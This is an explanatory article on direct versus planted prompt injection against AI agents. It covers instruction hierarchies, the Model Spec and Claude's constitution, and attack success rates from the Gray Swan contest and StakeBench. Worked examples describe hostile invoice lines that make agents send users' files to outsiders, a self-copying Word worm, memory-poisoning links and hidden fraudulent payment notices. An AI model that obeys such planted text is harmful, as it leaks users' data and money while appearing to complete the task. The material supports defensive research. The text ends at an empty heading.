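# Prompt injection that arrives with the user's request and prompt injection planted in stored content

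## What are the two ways an attack reaches an agent?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes text that, once it is in the model's input, makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of the people it serves. The text can be ordinary sentences, and the attacker needs no flaw in the program code or stolen password. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that work in steps, calling tools such as a browser or a mailbox and reading the results until a task is done. An agent that follows the wrong instructions can forward private mail or spend money, whereas a chatbot gives a bad answer.

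Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize an invoice that contains a line telling any AI that processes it to send the user's files to an outside address. The line can reach the agent in two ways. If the user attaches the invoice to the request, the line is in the agent's input when the task starts. This is an attack delivered with the request, a category that also includes text somebody types, pastes or loads by clicking a link. If the invoice is instead in the user's mailbox and the agent finds and opens it there, it is a planted attack. Researchers usually call these direct and indirect prompt injection, although they use "direct" for several different situations.

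### One stream of text

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and continues it. That sequence contains everything the model has to work with: the operator's instructions, the user's questions, the conversation so far, documents fetched from elsewhere and the model's own reasoning (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, 2026).

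The software that runs the model wraps each stretch of text in a label, called a role. The system role marks the operator's standing instructions, the user role the person's messages, the assistant role the model's own replies, and the tool role whatever a tool returned. Models that reason before answering have another label for that reasoning, and some providers add a developer role for the company that built the application. The labels indicate authority as well as origin, and the laboratories publish rules on which sources may command the agent. Ye and colleagues describe text under the tool label as material for the model to use but never obey. But the labels are themselves tokens in the same stream as the text they mark. The model learned their meaning in training, and nothing in the stream forces it to respect them.

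An agent adds a loop. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, a study of attacks on shopping agents, write the loop down compactly. The user sets a task *x*. At each step *t* the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ, such as the contents of a web page, and picks an action *a*ₜ, such as a click or a purchase. The choice depends on the whole history up to that point:

*h*ₜ = {*x*, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ}, and *a*ₜ = A(*h*ₜ),

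where A stands for the agent. The result of each action joins the history, and the agent picks its next action from the longer history. The weakness is already there in the notation. The user's task *x* and the observations, which may come from anybody, sit side by side in *h*ₜ, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent "has no reliable mechanism" for treating the task as instruction and the rest as data.

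### The invoice, attached and found

In the first run, the user attaches the invoice. The application extracts its text and places it in the input next to the request. White text on a white background is invisible on the page, but it usually comes through extraction as ordinary text. So before the agent takes its first step, its input contains the operator's instructions, the user's request, the amounts due and the hostile line. If the model treats that line as part of what the user wants, its first tool call may collect the files.

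In the second run, the user attaches nothing and only asks for a summary of the supplier's latest invoice, so the initial input contains no hostile text. The agent calls the mailbox tool once to search for the message and again to open it. The tool result contains the invoice text, including the hostile line, which enters the history at the second or third step under the tool label. The agent's next action depends on that line, as it would in the first run.

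The words, their author and the harm they can do are the same in both runs. The runs differ in the label, the moment of arrival and who or what chose the document. The user chose the attached file, which a model might take as a sign that the user approves of its contents, whereas the agent chose the email. The label is the least dependable of these differences, because some applications pass attachments to the model through a file-reading tool, which gives the attached invoice the tool label too.

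### Where the names come from

The term "prompt injection" became common in September 2022, shortly after Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, would abandon a translation task if the passage contained an instruction to write something else. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A careless website builds a database command by joining its own code to whatever a visitor types into a form, so a visitor who types code can get the database to run it. Programs that used GPT-3 built their prompts the same way, by adding the visitor's text to a fixed instruction.

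Databases have a good defense against this. The program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database never executes the text. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but one OpenAI model already accepted an instruction and an input separately, and injections in the input still worked. By April 2023 he had added a note that such a separation was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current design of language models.

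Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, studied the attack on GPT-3 two months after Willison's post and distinguished two aims. In goal hijacking, the attacker diverts the model from its task, and in prompt leaking, the attacker gets it to reveal its instructions. Their attacker was a malicious user, but one of Willison's earlier examples involved a bot that found and read hostile text other people had posted, much as a browsing agent does now. The bot, released on Twitter by a recruitment startup, answered any public mention of remote work, and strangers wrote tweets that made it disclose its instructions and issue threats.

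In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which someone other than the user prompts the model, and called them indirect prompt injection. Their demonstrations included Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions on the page affected the chatbot even when the user couldn't see them. The attacker could therefore put instructions on a page the victim was likely to open, without needing access to the victim's chat.

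### What "direct" can mean

Sometimes the attacker is the user. A customer types instructions that make a company's agent break the company's rules, and the victim is the company or another customer. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which uses "attacker" in this sense, reports on a contest run by the security firm Gray Swan AI with the UK AI Security Institute, in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models. In one example, a participant posing as a user got a medical assistant to open another patient's records.

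In other cases, an honest user brings in the hostile text. The attached invoice is one example. Greshake and colleagues describe another, in which a website adds a hidden prompt to a passage that a visitor copies and pastes into ChatGPT. The user is the victim here, even though the hostile text may be labeled as coming from the user.

Classifications differ on this case. Greshake and colleagues list it among the ways to deliver an indirect injection. The US standards agency's taxonomy, NIST (2025), sorts attacks by what the attacker has to control. A direct attack requires query access, meaning the ability to send prompts to the model, while an indirect attack requires control over a resource. The supplier who wrote the invoice is therefore making an indirect attack, no matter who attaches the file. Ye and colleagues sort attacks by whether they arrive through the user or a tool, and equate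 those channels with direct and indirect, so a pasted invoice counts as direct.

Wang and colleagues use "direct" in another sense, for an attack that replaces the user's task *x* with an altered task *x*′ before it reaches the agent. The user is honest and has brought in nothing hostile. An indirect attack, in their usage, leaves *x* alone and alters the environment. They include the direct attack as a reference condition and acknowledge that it gives the attacker more access than a seller or reviewer on a real shopping site would have.

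A success rate for "direct" injection may therefore measure how well an agent resists its own user, how well it protects a user who unknowingly attached a malicious file, or how it handles a forged request. There is little reason to expect these three rates to be the same. An agent that sends files when its user asks is usually doing its job, but one that sends them because of a line in an invoice has failed. A forged request may look exactly like a real one.

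### Where text can wait

An attacker can plant text in nearly anything an agent reads. Web pages are the best-known place, and an attacker can use ordinary search-engine optimization to move a poisoned page up the results. The attacker doesn't need to own the site. Wang and colleagues, for example, plant attacks only in product reviews, ratings and sellers' product information, all of which ordinary marketplace participants can write. Email is even easier to use, since anyone who knows the address can send a message.

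Files can carry an attack from one person to the next. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure*, described a Word document in which a researcher had hidden instructions. These made Microsoft's Copilot assistant alter a report and copy the same instructions into the finished file, which could then affect the next document. Microsoft had issued two fixes by the time the article appeared, but neither removed the underlying flaw.

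Many company assistants retrieve passages from an index of internal documents, and one poisoned document in the index will come up whenever a question matches it. Attackers can also plant instructions in code libraries and system logs. An attacker can plant only a short instruction to fetch a longer text from elsewhere, or put the words inside an image.

Attacks can also be planted in two less obvious places, tool descriptions and memory. A tool description tells the agent what a tool does. The agent reads it before using any tool, so a dishonest tool maker can influence an agent that never calls the tool. Memory is the set of notes an assistant keeps between conversations, and hostile text saved there can return in a later task. In both cases, the text may be in the input before the agent takes its first step, just like an attachment. These are still planted attacks, because the text was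 already stored and the user did not submit it with the request.

| Path | Who wrote the text | Who put it in the input | When | Could the user have seen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User attacks the agent | The user | The user | At the start or in a later message | Yes |
| Pasted text or attached file | An outsider | The user | With the request | Yes, unless the text is hidden |
| Link that fills in a prompt | An outsider | The user, by clicking | With the request | Yes, in the link's address or the input box |
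| Altered request | The user and an attacker | The attacker | Before the request reaches the agent | Often not |
| Web page, email, stored file or search index | An outsider | The agent, through a tool call | During the task | Only by opening the same item, and not if the text is hidden |
| Reply from an online service | The service, or someone who controls it | The agent, through a tool call | During the task | Only in a record of the agent's steps |
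| Tool description | The tool's maker | The application | Usually before the first step | Rarely without looking for it |
| Memory | An outsider, in an earlier session | The application or the agent | In a later task | Yes, if the product displays its saved notes |

### Two cases from 2026

Companies already use links that fill in a prompt. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, all designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The companies mainly used a button marked "Summarize with AI", which linked to an assistant such as Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude and had a prompt written into the address. Clicking the button opened the assistant and entered the prompt as if the user had typed it. The prompt contained both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

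The senders were legitimate businesses in fields including health and finance, and free software for making such buttons was easy to get. A careful user could have read the whole prompt by hovering over the button. Microsoft counted attempts but gave no success rate. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and the company could no longer reproduce several behaviors reported earlier. Links can also do more serious harm than advertising. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* described how the security firm Varonis had used malicious links in a chain of flaws that let Copilot leak sensitive data. Microsoft has patched the flaw.

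In the other case, a large cloud provider wrote text that agents encountered in the middle of their work. The Hacker News reported in *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) that a developer noticed in early December that routine queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool were failing. Some returned about 7,000 bytes of English text addressed to the AI agent running them. The text contained requests for the computer's login name, its public IP address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, operating instructions and tools, none of which had anything to do with the queries.

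Alibaba Cloud confirmed the practice, calling the responses a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and said it would no longer send such material in the form of prompts. The developer supplied none of the information, and there is no evidence that any agent did. His checks of the server's certificate suggest that the service itself sent the responses, but he ran them on one machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the behavior. The text may not have been stored in a file beforehand, since the server returned it in reply to a call. This makes little difference to the agent, because an honest user had set an ordinary task and the instructions arrived in a tool result.

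### How researchers count success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Its value depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the Gray Swan contest made about 1.8 million attempts, and a little over 62,000 succeeded, which is roughly 3%. The organizers' own rate, which divides successes by user sessions, averages 12.7%. Attacks succeeded at least once against every model on every target behavior, so the rate by behavior is 100%. This last figure is the most informative for anyone whose attacker can keep trying, for example by planting text on a thousand pages.

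Studies also define success differently. Ye and colleagues gave an agent a web page to summarize on a machine that held a file of secrets, a setup close to the invoice example. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent uploaded the file to an outside server. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of how well defenses hold up, includes a human contest on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for agents with tools. Contestants scored only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. The study's automated attacks had to meet an easier standard, since the agent needed to complete only the attacker's task.

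Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes. Any evaluation of a defense should include it, because an agent that refuses to open email is safe from a planted invoice but can't summarize invoices for the user. Wang and colleagues measure roughly the reverse, the share of runs in which an attack materially disrupts the user's task, and they consider it alongside attack success. The combination they treat as most worrying is "stealthy parasitism", where the attack succeeds and the agent still completes the task. In the invoice example, the user would get a correct summary while the agent sent the files elsewhere, and would have no reason to investigate. In their tests, attacks aimed at the user succeeded in about half of all runs and left the user's task largely intact.

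An adaptive attack is one the attacker designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defense. Many benchmarks instead replay a fixed list of attack texts, and a model may do well because it has learned their patterns. Ye and colleagues note that human testers and adaptive attacks routinely defeat models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks, at success rates approaching 100%.

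## How is an agent supposed to treat text from each source?

When we call an attack successful, we assume that the agent should have treated the hostile text differently. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describe how the companies' models should treat text from each source. Both companies warn that their models don't always follow these documents.

### OpenAI's chain of command

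OpenAI (2025) assigns a level of authority to each rule in the Model Spec and each instruction from a developer or user, a ranking it calls the chain of command. When two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which developers and users can't change, from defaults, which they can. Some defaults, such as objectivity, change only if a user explicitly asks, while defaults about tone can change in response to hints in the conversation.

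The first edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, ranked the platform (OpenAI itself) first, then the developer, the user and finally the tool. Under a separate rule, quoted in the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the model was to assume by default that file attachments, tool outputs, images and other media, and quoted text in any message contained untrusted data, and to treat any instructions in them as information. "Quoted" meant text in quotation marks or in one of three common data formats. In early 2025 OpenAI changed the bottom rank from "tool" to "untrusted text", which put it below even OpenAI's own style guidelines. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* called the new order clearer but mostly the same in effect. The new name fits the invoice better, because an attached invoice is untrusted text but may not arrive through a tool.

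The current edition of the Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that OpenAI reorganized the document around five values and placed an updated chain of command under one of them, faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". Rules at the highest level, called root, still come only from the Spec, so any claim to root authority in a web page is false.

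Two of the changes matter for prompt injection. The old list of risks had a single entry for harmful instructions, but the new one separates third-party manipulation from harmful instructions by users and developers. OpenAI also added a section on context, which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) described as covering memories, past conversations and material from tools. The model should use such context to understand what people intend and prefer. An attacker can try to exploit this by planting text that misleads the agent about the user without giving any order. For example, an email might falsely state that the user always forwards invoices to a certain address.

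### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) uses the word "principals" for the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to. These are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Claude should trust them in roughly that order, though operators cannot take away certain protections that users have.

Documents, search results and tool results are "conversational inputs", not principals, and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. The category explicitly includes both content that a principal provides, such as a document the user shares, and content that Claude retrieves itself, such as search results. The same rule therefore applies to the attached invoice and the invoice in the mailbox. If Claude obeys the injected instruction more often in one case than in the other, nothing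 in the constitution justifies the difference.

An agent still has to judge how far to believe the information it reads. Claude might reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool and be skeptical of a low-quality website. This matters because an attacker can sometimes succeed with a false statement instead of an instruction. For example, an attacker might send an invoice with a false notice that the supplier's bank account has changed. If the user has asked the agent to pay the supplier and the agent believes the notice, it will send the money to the wrong account while following only the user's instructions.

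### The ranking as a formula

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the ranking, with system first, then developer, user and tool. The paper presents a dataset for training models to follow the instruction hierarchy, which is the general name for such a ranking.

Start with *B*₀, the set of all possible responses. Each role's instructions define a set *C*ᵢ of acceptable responses, where *i* runs from 1 for the system role to 4 for the tool role. Going down the ranking, update the set of permitted responses at each role:

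*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one response is in both sets,

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

A role's constraint is kept only if some response can satisfy both it and every constraint already kept. Guo and colleagues give the example of a system message that forbids revealing a PIN and a user who asks for it. No response can both keep the PIN secret and reveal it, so the model drops the user's request and refuses.

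In the example of the invoice in the mailbox, suppose the developer has forbidden the agent to send anything outside the company. A "response" here means everything the agent does until the task ends.

1. The system role removes responses that break the provider's safety rules.
2. The developer role removes every response in which the agent sends something to an outside address.
3. The user role keeps only the responses that include a summary of the invoice.
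4. The tool role, through the hostile line, asks for responses that send the user's files to an outside address. None are left, so the set stays as it was after step 3.

The agent summarizes the invoice and ignores the line, as it should.

### A gap in the formula

Suppose instead that the developer never mentioned outside addresses. After step 3, the set contains some responses that summarize the invoice and stop, and others that also send the files to the attacker. Only the second group is compatible with the hostile line, so the agent must discard the first. An agent that followed the formula exactly would therefore have to carry out the attack.

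Under this rule, an attacker does best by not contradicting the user. The agent rejects an instruction to abandon the summary and send the files, but follows one to send a copy in addition to writing the summary. This second kind of attack is the "stealthy parasitism" that most worried Wang and colleagues.

The formula gives the right answer if the user's request is read to include unstated wishes. Someone who asks for a summary surely doesn't want strangers to receive their files, so the user's set *C*₃ should exclude responses that send them. OpenAI's approach supports this reading, since the model is supposed to follow the spirit as well as the letter of higher-ranked instructions. But the ranking then contributes little, and the agent's safety depends on how well the model guesses those wishes. Sending private files to a stranger is an easy case. If an invoice asks for confirmation that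 it arrived, it is harder to say whether the user would mind the agent sending that confirmation to the supplier.

Guo and colleagues describe tool messages as untrusted and show their trained model ignoring an injected instruction in a tool result, so they clearly intend a stricter rule than their formula states. The formula reflects the training tasks, most of which pair a high-priority instruction with a conflicting low-priority message. A short program then checks the response against the high-priority instruction. A response would pass if it obeyed that instruction and also did something extra for the attacker that didn't conflict with it.

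### Giving outside text no authority

The simplest repair is to stop narrowing the set of permitted responses after the user role. Tool text can then change only what the agent believes about the world, and so which permitted response seems best. This is close to OpenAI's 2024 rule and Anthropic's constitution, under which models should treat instructions in tool text as information. Sending the files is still permitted, because nobody with authority has forbidden it, but the agent no longer has a reason to do it.

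An older proposal allows outside text some authority if it serves the task. Wallace and colleagues, who introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024, divided lower-ranked instructions into aligned and misaligned ones. The model should follow aligned instructions, which share the goals of the higher-ranked ones. Misaligned instructions either oppose those goals or have nothing to do with them. This definition covers the request for an extra copy, which the formula misses. The request contradicts nothing, but it is misaligned because it has nothing to do with summarizing an invoice.

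The alignment test is vulnerable because the attacker writes the text that the agent has to judge. A demand to upload the user's files looks out of place in an invoice, but a demand to upload last month's bank statement "to match the payment" looks like bookkeeping. A rule that gives the text no authority is harder to exploit this way, because relevance alone doesn't make an instruction binding. But the agent still has to decide whether uploading the statement is a sensible way to do what the user asked, so a good pretext can work under either rule.

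| Situation | The formula as written | Follow aligned instructions | No authority for outside text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored invoice asks for the user's files, and the developer forbids outside messages | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| The same invoice, with no rule from the developer | Obeyed | Ignored as unrelated to the task | Ignored |
| The user asks the agent to pay, and the invoice asks for a reference number on the payment | Obeyed | Obeyed | Not binding, but the agent can use the number to pay correctly |
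| The user pastes the hostile invoice into the request without quotation marks | Obeyed unless it conflicts with the request or a higher role | Obeyed if it fits the developer's goals | Ignored only if the model recognizes it as outside text |

### Hostile text inside the user's message

The last row of the table is a hard case for any ranking by role, because a ranking can only settle conflicts between different roles. When a user copies the invoice text into the chat, the request and the hostile line both arrive under the user label, so the formula treats them as a single constraint set, *C*₃. If the line is compatible with the request, the agent has to satisfy both, and the attacker's words outrank every tool result. If the line contradicts the request, no response satisfies both, so *C*₃ is empty and the formula drops the real request along with the fake one.

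User-level authority is also useful to an attacker, because a user can change many of the model's defaults. The October 2026 edition of the Model Spec treats the principle of controlling and communicating side effects as one of these defaults. Mowshowitz regretted this change, although it may make little practical difference, since users could already permit a great deal. If the model mistakes a pasted line for the user's own words, that line could waive the same protections.

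The laboratories' rules address part of this problem by separating quoted or shared material from the rest of a message. OpenAI's 2024 rule applied to quoted text in any message, including the user's, and to attachments. Anthropic's category of conversational inputs includes documents that users share. But people often paste text without quotation marks, so nothing marks where the invoice begins or ends. The model has to infer this from the wording and layout, and an attacker can write the last lines of the invoice to resemble the user's next sentence. The rules can help only as far as the model can distinguish the user's text from the attacker's.

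Anthropic also says Claude should be wary of giving more than user-level trust to unverified text in the user's turn that purports to come from the operator or Anthropic. Askell and colleagues make an exception for requests to be more cautious, such as a request not to curse, because Claude would follow those from a user anyway. This safeguard stops pasted text from gaining more authority than the user has, but the attacker who planted the line in the invoice needs only the user's authority, because the user is allowed to send those files.

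### When the user lends a file authority

Some tasks require an agent to follow instructions in a document. A programmer may ask it to install a library according to the setup file, or an employee may ask it to do whatever a manager's email says. A ban on following instructions in files would make the agent useless for this work. Anthropic's example of a shared email allows for such tasks. Claude should not follow the email's instructions directly, but should take them into account when acting on its principals' guidance, and "do what this email says" is guidance from a principal. OpenAI's 2024 rule applied "by default", which also implies that somebody could change it.

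It is less clear how much authority a user can lend to a file in this way. One limit is that users can't lend more authority than they have. Anthropic lets operators raise a user's permissions to the operator's level but no higher, and by the same logic a user can't give a file permission to override the developer. This limit protects the developer but does little for the user, whose own files and accounts are at stake, because the user has the legal right to give them all away.

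The user's purpose in pointing to a file further limits the authority it carries. A programmer who points to a setup file wants a working library, so the agent may download packages and edit settings, but it shouldn't upload the programmer's passwords even if line 12 contains an instruction to do so. This is a sensible reading of the request, but the boundary isn't sharp, because legitimate setup files sometimes require administrator rights or include a step to switch off a security check, and a malicious file can include the same steps. OpenAI's guidance on side effects helps here by favoring reversible actions, actions in proportion to the goal, and few bad surprises. Mowshowitz also reports that the new edition instructs the model to check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection. An agent that followed this advice would ask before doing anything drastic based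 on a file's instructions.

Users can also lend their authority vaguely. A user who tells an agent to "deal with my inbox" hasn't named any document, but most of the emails contain requests, and the user presumably wants the agent to act on some of them. The agent can't do the job if it refuses every request, but accepting every request would let anyone with the address command it. Planted injections are therefore harder to handle than injections in an attached file, because the programmer at least chose the setup file, while the attacker chooses what to send to the mailbox. A similar problem arises when a trusted file tells the agent to follow instructions on another page, which the user may never have seen and someone else may control.

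An agent can also give authority to text it passes on. In Anthropic's scheme, a Claude model that directs other Claude models, called subagents, acts as their operator or user and treats what they send back as information. Suppose the directing model opens the invoice and copies the hostile line into a subagent's task. The line was a planted attack on the directing model, but the subagent receives it as part of the request, with a principal's authority.

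## Which kind of attack succeeds more often?

Two large studies each tried both kinds of attack on one set of agents, and they got opposite results. In the contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in spring 2025, indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones. In StakeBench, the benchmark of shopping agents that Wang and colleagues released in June 2026, direct attacks succeeded more often against every agent. The results conflict largely because "direct" meant a hostile user in the contest and a forged request in StakeBench. Neither study tested the case of the attached invoice.

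### Hostile users in the 2025 contest

Contestants chose from 44 scenarios. In each one, an agent had simulated tools and a policy, and the contestant had to make it break that policy in a specified way. They could chat with the agent, or they could plant instructions in data it processed, such as a log entry that led it to change file permissions. The organizers encouraged both approaches, hid the models' names and offered $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives these success rates, as percentages of user sessions:

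| Policy violation | Indirect | Direct | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a prohibited action | 36.8 | 4.2 | 15.9 |
| Leaking confidential information | 29.8 | 7.8 | 17.1 |
| Producing prohibited content | 15.9 | 4.8 | 8.9 |
| Adopting a goal that overrides safety guidelines | – | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Every category | 27.1 | 5.7 | 12.7 |

Indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones in every category that has success rates for both kinds. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, where the harm comes from what the agent does with its tools, as in the invoice example. One category has no indirect rate, but this can't explain the overall gap, because direct attacks succeeded about as often in that category as in the others.

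The direct rate may be low because models get a lot of training in refusing users. In one scenario, the contestant has to get a shopping agent to buy a gun even though the agent knows its user is 14. That request is suspicious however the contestant words it. In an indirect attack, the user's request can be ordinary and the harmful instruction is in the data, where the model may be less alert. The contest didn't test this explanation. Contestants also picked their own targets and methods, so the two columns cover different attacks and amounts of effort.

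The comparison also depends on measuring success per session rather than per attempt. With 62,000 successes, a rate of 12.7% implies roughly 490,000 sessions, with between three and four attempts in each on average. If contestants made more attempts per session when they planted text, that alone would raise the indirect rate.

### The strongest attacks from the contest

Gray Swan then built a benchmark from the contest's successful attacks, and direct attacks look stronger on it. Anthropic reported the results in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report on testing that it published with the model. Gray Swan first ran only the indirect attacks. When it added direct attacks and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to produce content it should refuse, success rates rose for every model.

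The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates against that model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. These figures probably cover direct and indirect attacks together. For indirect attacks alone, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a success rate of 16.5% against Opus 4.5 after a hundred attempts, although Gray Swan had corrected some grading errors by then.

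The reversal makes sense because Gray Swan selected attacks for the benchmark that had worked against several models, which excluded the many failed direct attempts. A typical contestant who attacked an agent directly failed, but someone who reuses the best known attacks is much more likely to succeed. The contest rates are therefore a better guide to how often casual attackers succeed, and the benchmark rates to how often well-prepared ones do.

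Starting with Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped reporting the direct attacks because they involve a malicious user, whereas its prompt injection tests are about third parties who hijack the user's task.

### Forged requests in StakeBench

StakeBench runs in a simulated online shop. Wang and colleagues wrote nine direct and 13 indirect attack templates and filled in each one for 12 product categories, which gives 264 cases. They ran every case three times on each of four agents, for 1,296 direct and 1,872 indirect runs. The agents were two browsing systems, BrowserUse and NanoBrowser, each paired with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 also judged the runs, using the record of the agent's actions and the final state of the shop. Human annotators agreed with about 91% of its verdicts on whether an attack had succeeded.

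| Agent | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Gap in percentage points | Erratic runs under direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserUse with GPT-5 | 92.3% | 53.0% | 39.3 | 3.4% |
| NanoBrowser with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8% | 68.6% | 17.2 | 6.5% |
| NanoBrowser with GPT-5 | 79.0% | 41.7% | 37.3 | 9.3% |
| BrowserUse with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.9% | 53.9% | 23.0 | 14.8% |

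In one of the direct templates, the attack succeeds if the agent buys the product named in the altered request. An agent that does this is working as designed, and it has no original request to check against. Other templates give the agent more reason to be suspicious. One adds a fake store notice to the request, claiming that the payment system is down and that the agent must post the order details publicly.

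The last column of the table counts runs in which the agent went in circles, navigated unstably or otherwise malfunctioned. Across all four agents, the fewer such runs an agent had, the more often direct attacks on it succeeded. We would expect this if the direct rate largely measured how reliably an agent carries out its instructions. However, four agents are a small sample, and a malfunctioning agent will fail at the attacker's task as well as the user's. The indirect rates don't follow this pattern.

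The templates also set different standards for success. The direct version of an attack that inflates orders succeeds if the agent places more than one order. One of the indirect versions requires exactly three separate orders, so the attack doesn't count as successful if the agent places two, even though the agent has deviated from the user's task. The attack that traps an agent in a loop of product pages exists only in indirect form.

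Wang and colleagues conclude that changing the input directly is the stronger attack. But we can't infer from this how an agent would treat a hostile line in a file the user attached, because in that case the real request is still in the input.

Agent Security Bench, a 2024 benchmark, had a promising design for this question because it ran attacks along several delivery paths on the same agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports attack success rates above 60% for both this benchmark and InjecAgent, another early one, on the leading models of the time. That figure doesn't separate the delivery paths, and the models are long out of date. A cleaner method keeps the attack text identical and changes only its location, as *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) does with tool results and tool descriptions.

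### Reaching the text and obeying it

The agent has to find a planted invoice, so the attack can fail before the model has read a word of it. The chance of success is therefore the product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(reach) × P(obey | reach),

where "reach" means that the hostile text enters the agent's input, and "obey" means that the agent then carries out the attacker's goal. For text delivered with the request, P(reach) is close to 1.

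An experiment by Wang and colleagues lets us estimate both factors for one kind of attack. They planted reviews that steered BrowserUse toward a product the attacker preferred, and varied only where the agent began. The attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs when the agent started at the shop's home page and had to do the whole task, and in 97.2% when it started at the injected text.

In the runs that started at the text, P(reach) is 1, so P(obey | reach) is 0.972. If the agent obeys just as often when it arrives after a full search, then

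P(reach) = 0.708 / 0.972 ≈ 0.73.

On that assumption, the agent failed to reach the planted text in about 27% of full runs. After reviewing the records, Wang and colleagues also thought that starting the agent at the text probably removed earlier failures without making it more gullible. The assumption could still be wrong, because an agent that has spent twenty steps on the user's task might be harder to divert from it. If the agent obeyed the planted text only 80% of the time after reaching it, it would have reached the text in about 89% of full runs. It must have reached the text in at least 70.8% of them, since no attack in this test could succeed otherwise.

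These numbers come from one browsing system and one type of purchase. The tasks also made the injected text easy for the agent to find, because StakeBench users typically ask it to check recent reviews, where the attacks were planted.

An agent browsing the open web is unlikely to meet planted instructions by chance. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and Acharya (2026) analyzed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. Some were meant to manipulate reputations or hiring, while others only told AI systems to leave the content alone or were meant to detect bots. This average is a poor guide to the risk of a targeted attack, because someone who emails the user or reviews a popular product is far more likely to reach the agent than someone who posts on an obscure page.

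An injection that arrives with the request can work only if a person first attaches the file, pastes the passage or clicks the link. Neither StakeBench nor the 2025 contest measured how often people do that, and a fair comparison of the two kinds of attack would have to include it. An injection in an invoice could work every time a user attaches the file and still rarely succeed overall, if users seldom attach invoices from strangers.

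### What makes an agent obey

How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on the attacker's goal, which Wang and colleagues varied in their purchasing attack. When the attacker promoted a product in the same category as the one the user wanted, the attack succeeded in 71% of runs on BrowserUse and 79% on NanoBrowser. For a product in another category, the rates fell to 31% and 28%. When the goal was unrelated to buying, the rate fell to 6% on BrowserUse but stayed at 28% on NanoBrowser.

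The user's wording also affects how often attacks succeed. Some requests in StakeBench let the agent buy a substitute if the reviews recommend one, and many let it complete the purchase. In a test on one template, the attack succeeded in 77.8% of runs with the full request. The rate was 66.0% without the permission to complete the purchase and 61.1% without the background that made the task seem urgent. So part of what StakeBench counts as attack success comes from discretion that the user gave the agent, such as permission to buy what the reviews recommend when the attacker is one of the reviewers.

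Other information on the page can help the agent resist an attack. Wang and colleagues tested a hostile review meant to make the agent cancel a purchase. When they paired the review with a rating that contradicted it, the attack's success rate fell from 55.6% to 19.4% with GPT-5 but stayed at 86.1% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. This protection is weak even for GPT-5, because whoever writes the review also chooses the rating.

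Attackers can use images instead of text. In a small test with three packs of the same soft drink, Wang and colleagues added false promotional cues to the picture of the least popular pack. Agents then chose it 77% of the time, up from 10%. A low rating next to the altered picture reduced this to 23%.

An attack's success also depends on where the text is planted. *LivePI* (2026) tested agents with text planted in several places and found that group-chat messages worked against every model. For email and local documents, a stronger model such as Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the risk substantially. Group chat falls between direct and indirect injection, because an outsider addresses the agent by name in a place where its user may also give it orders. The failure of every model suggests that part of the problem is how the agent software handles chat messages, which a better model can't easily fix.

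### The 2026 contest

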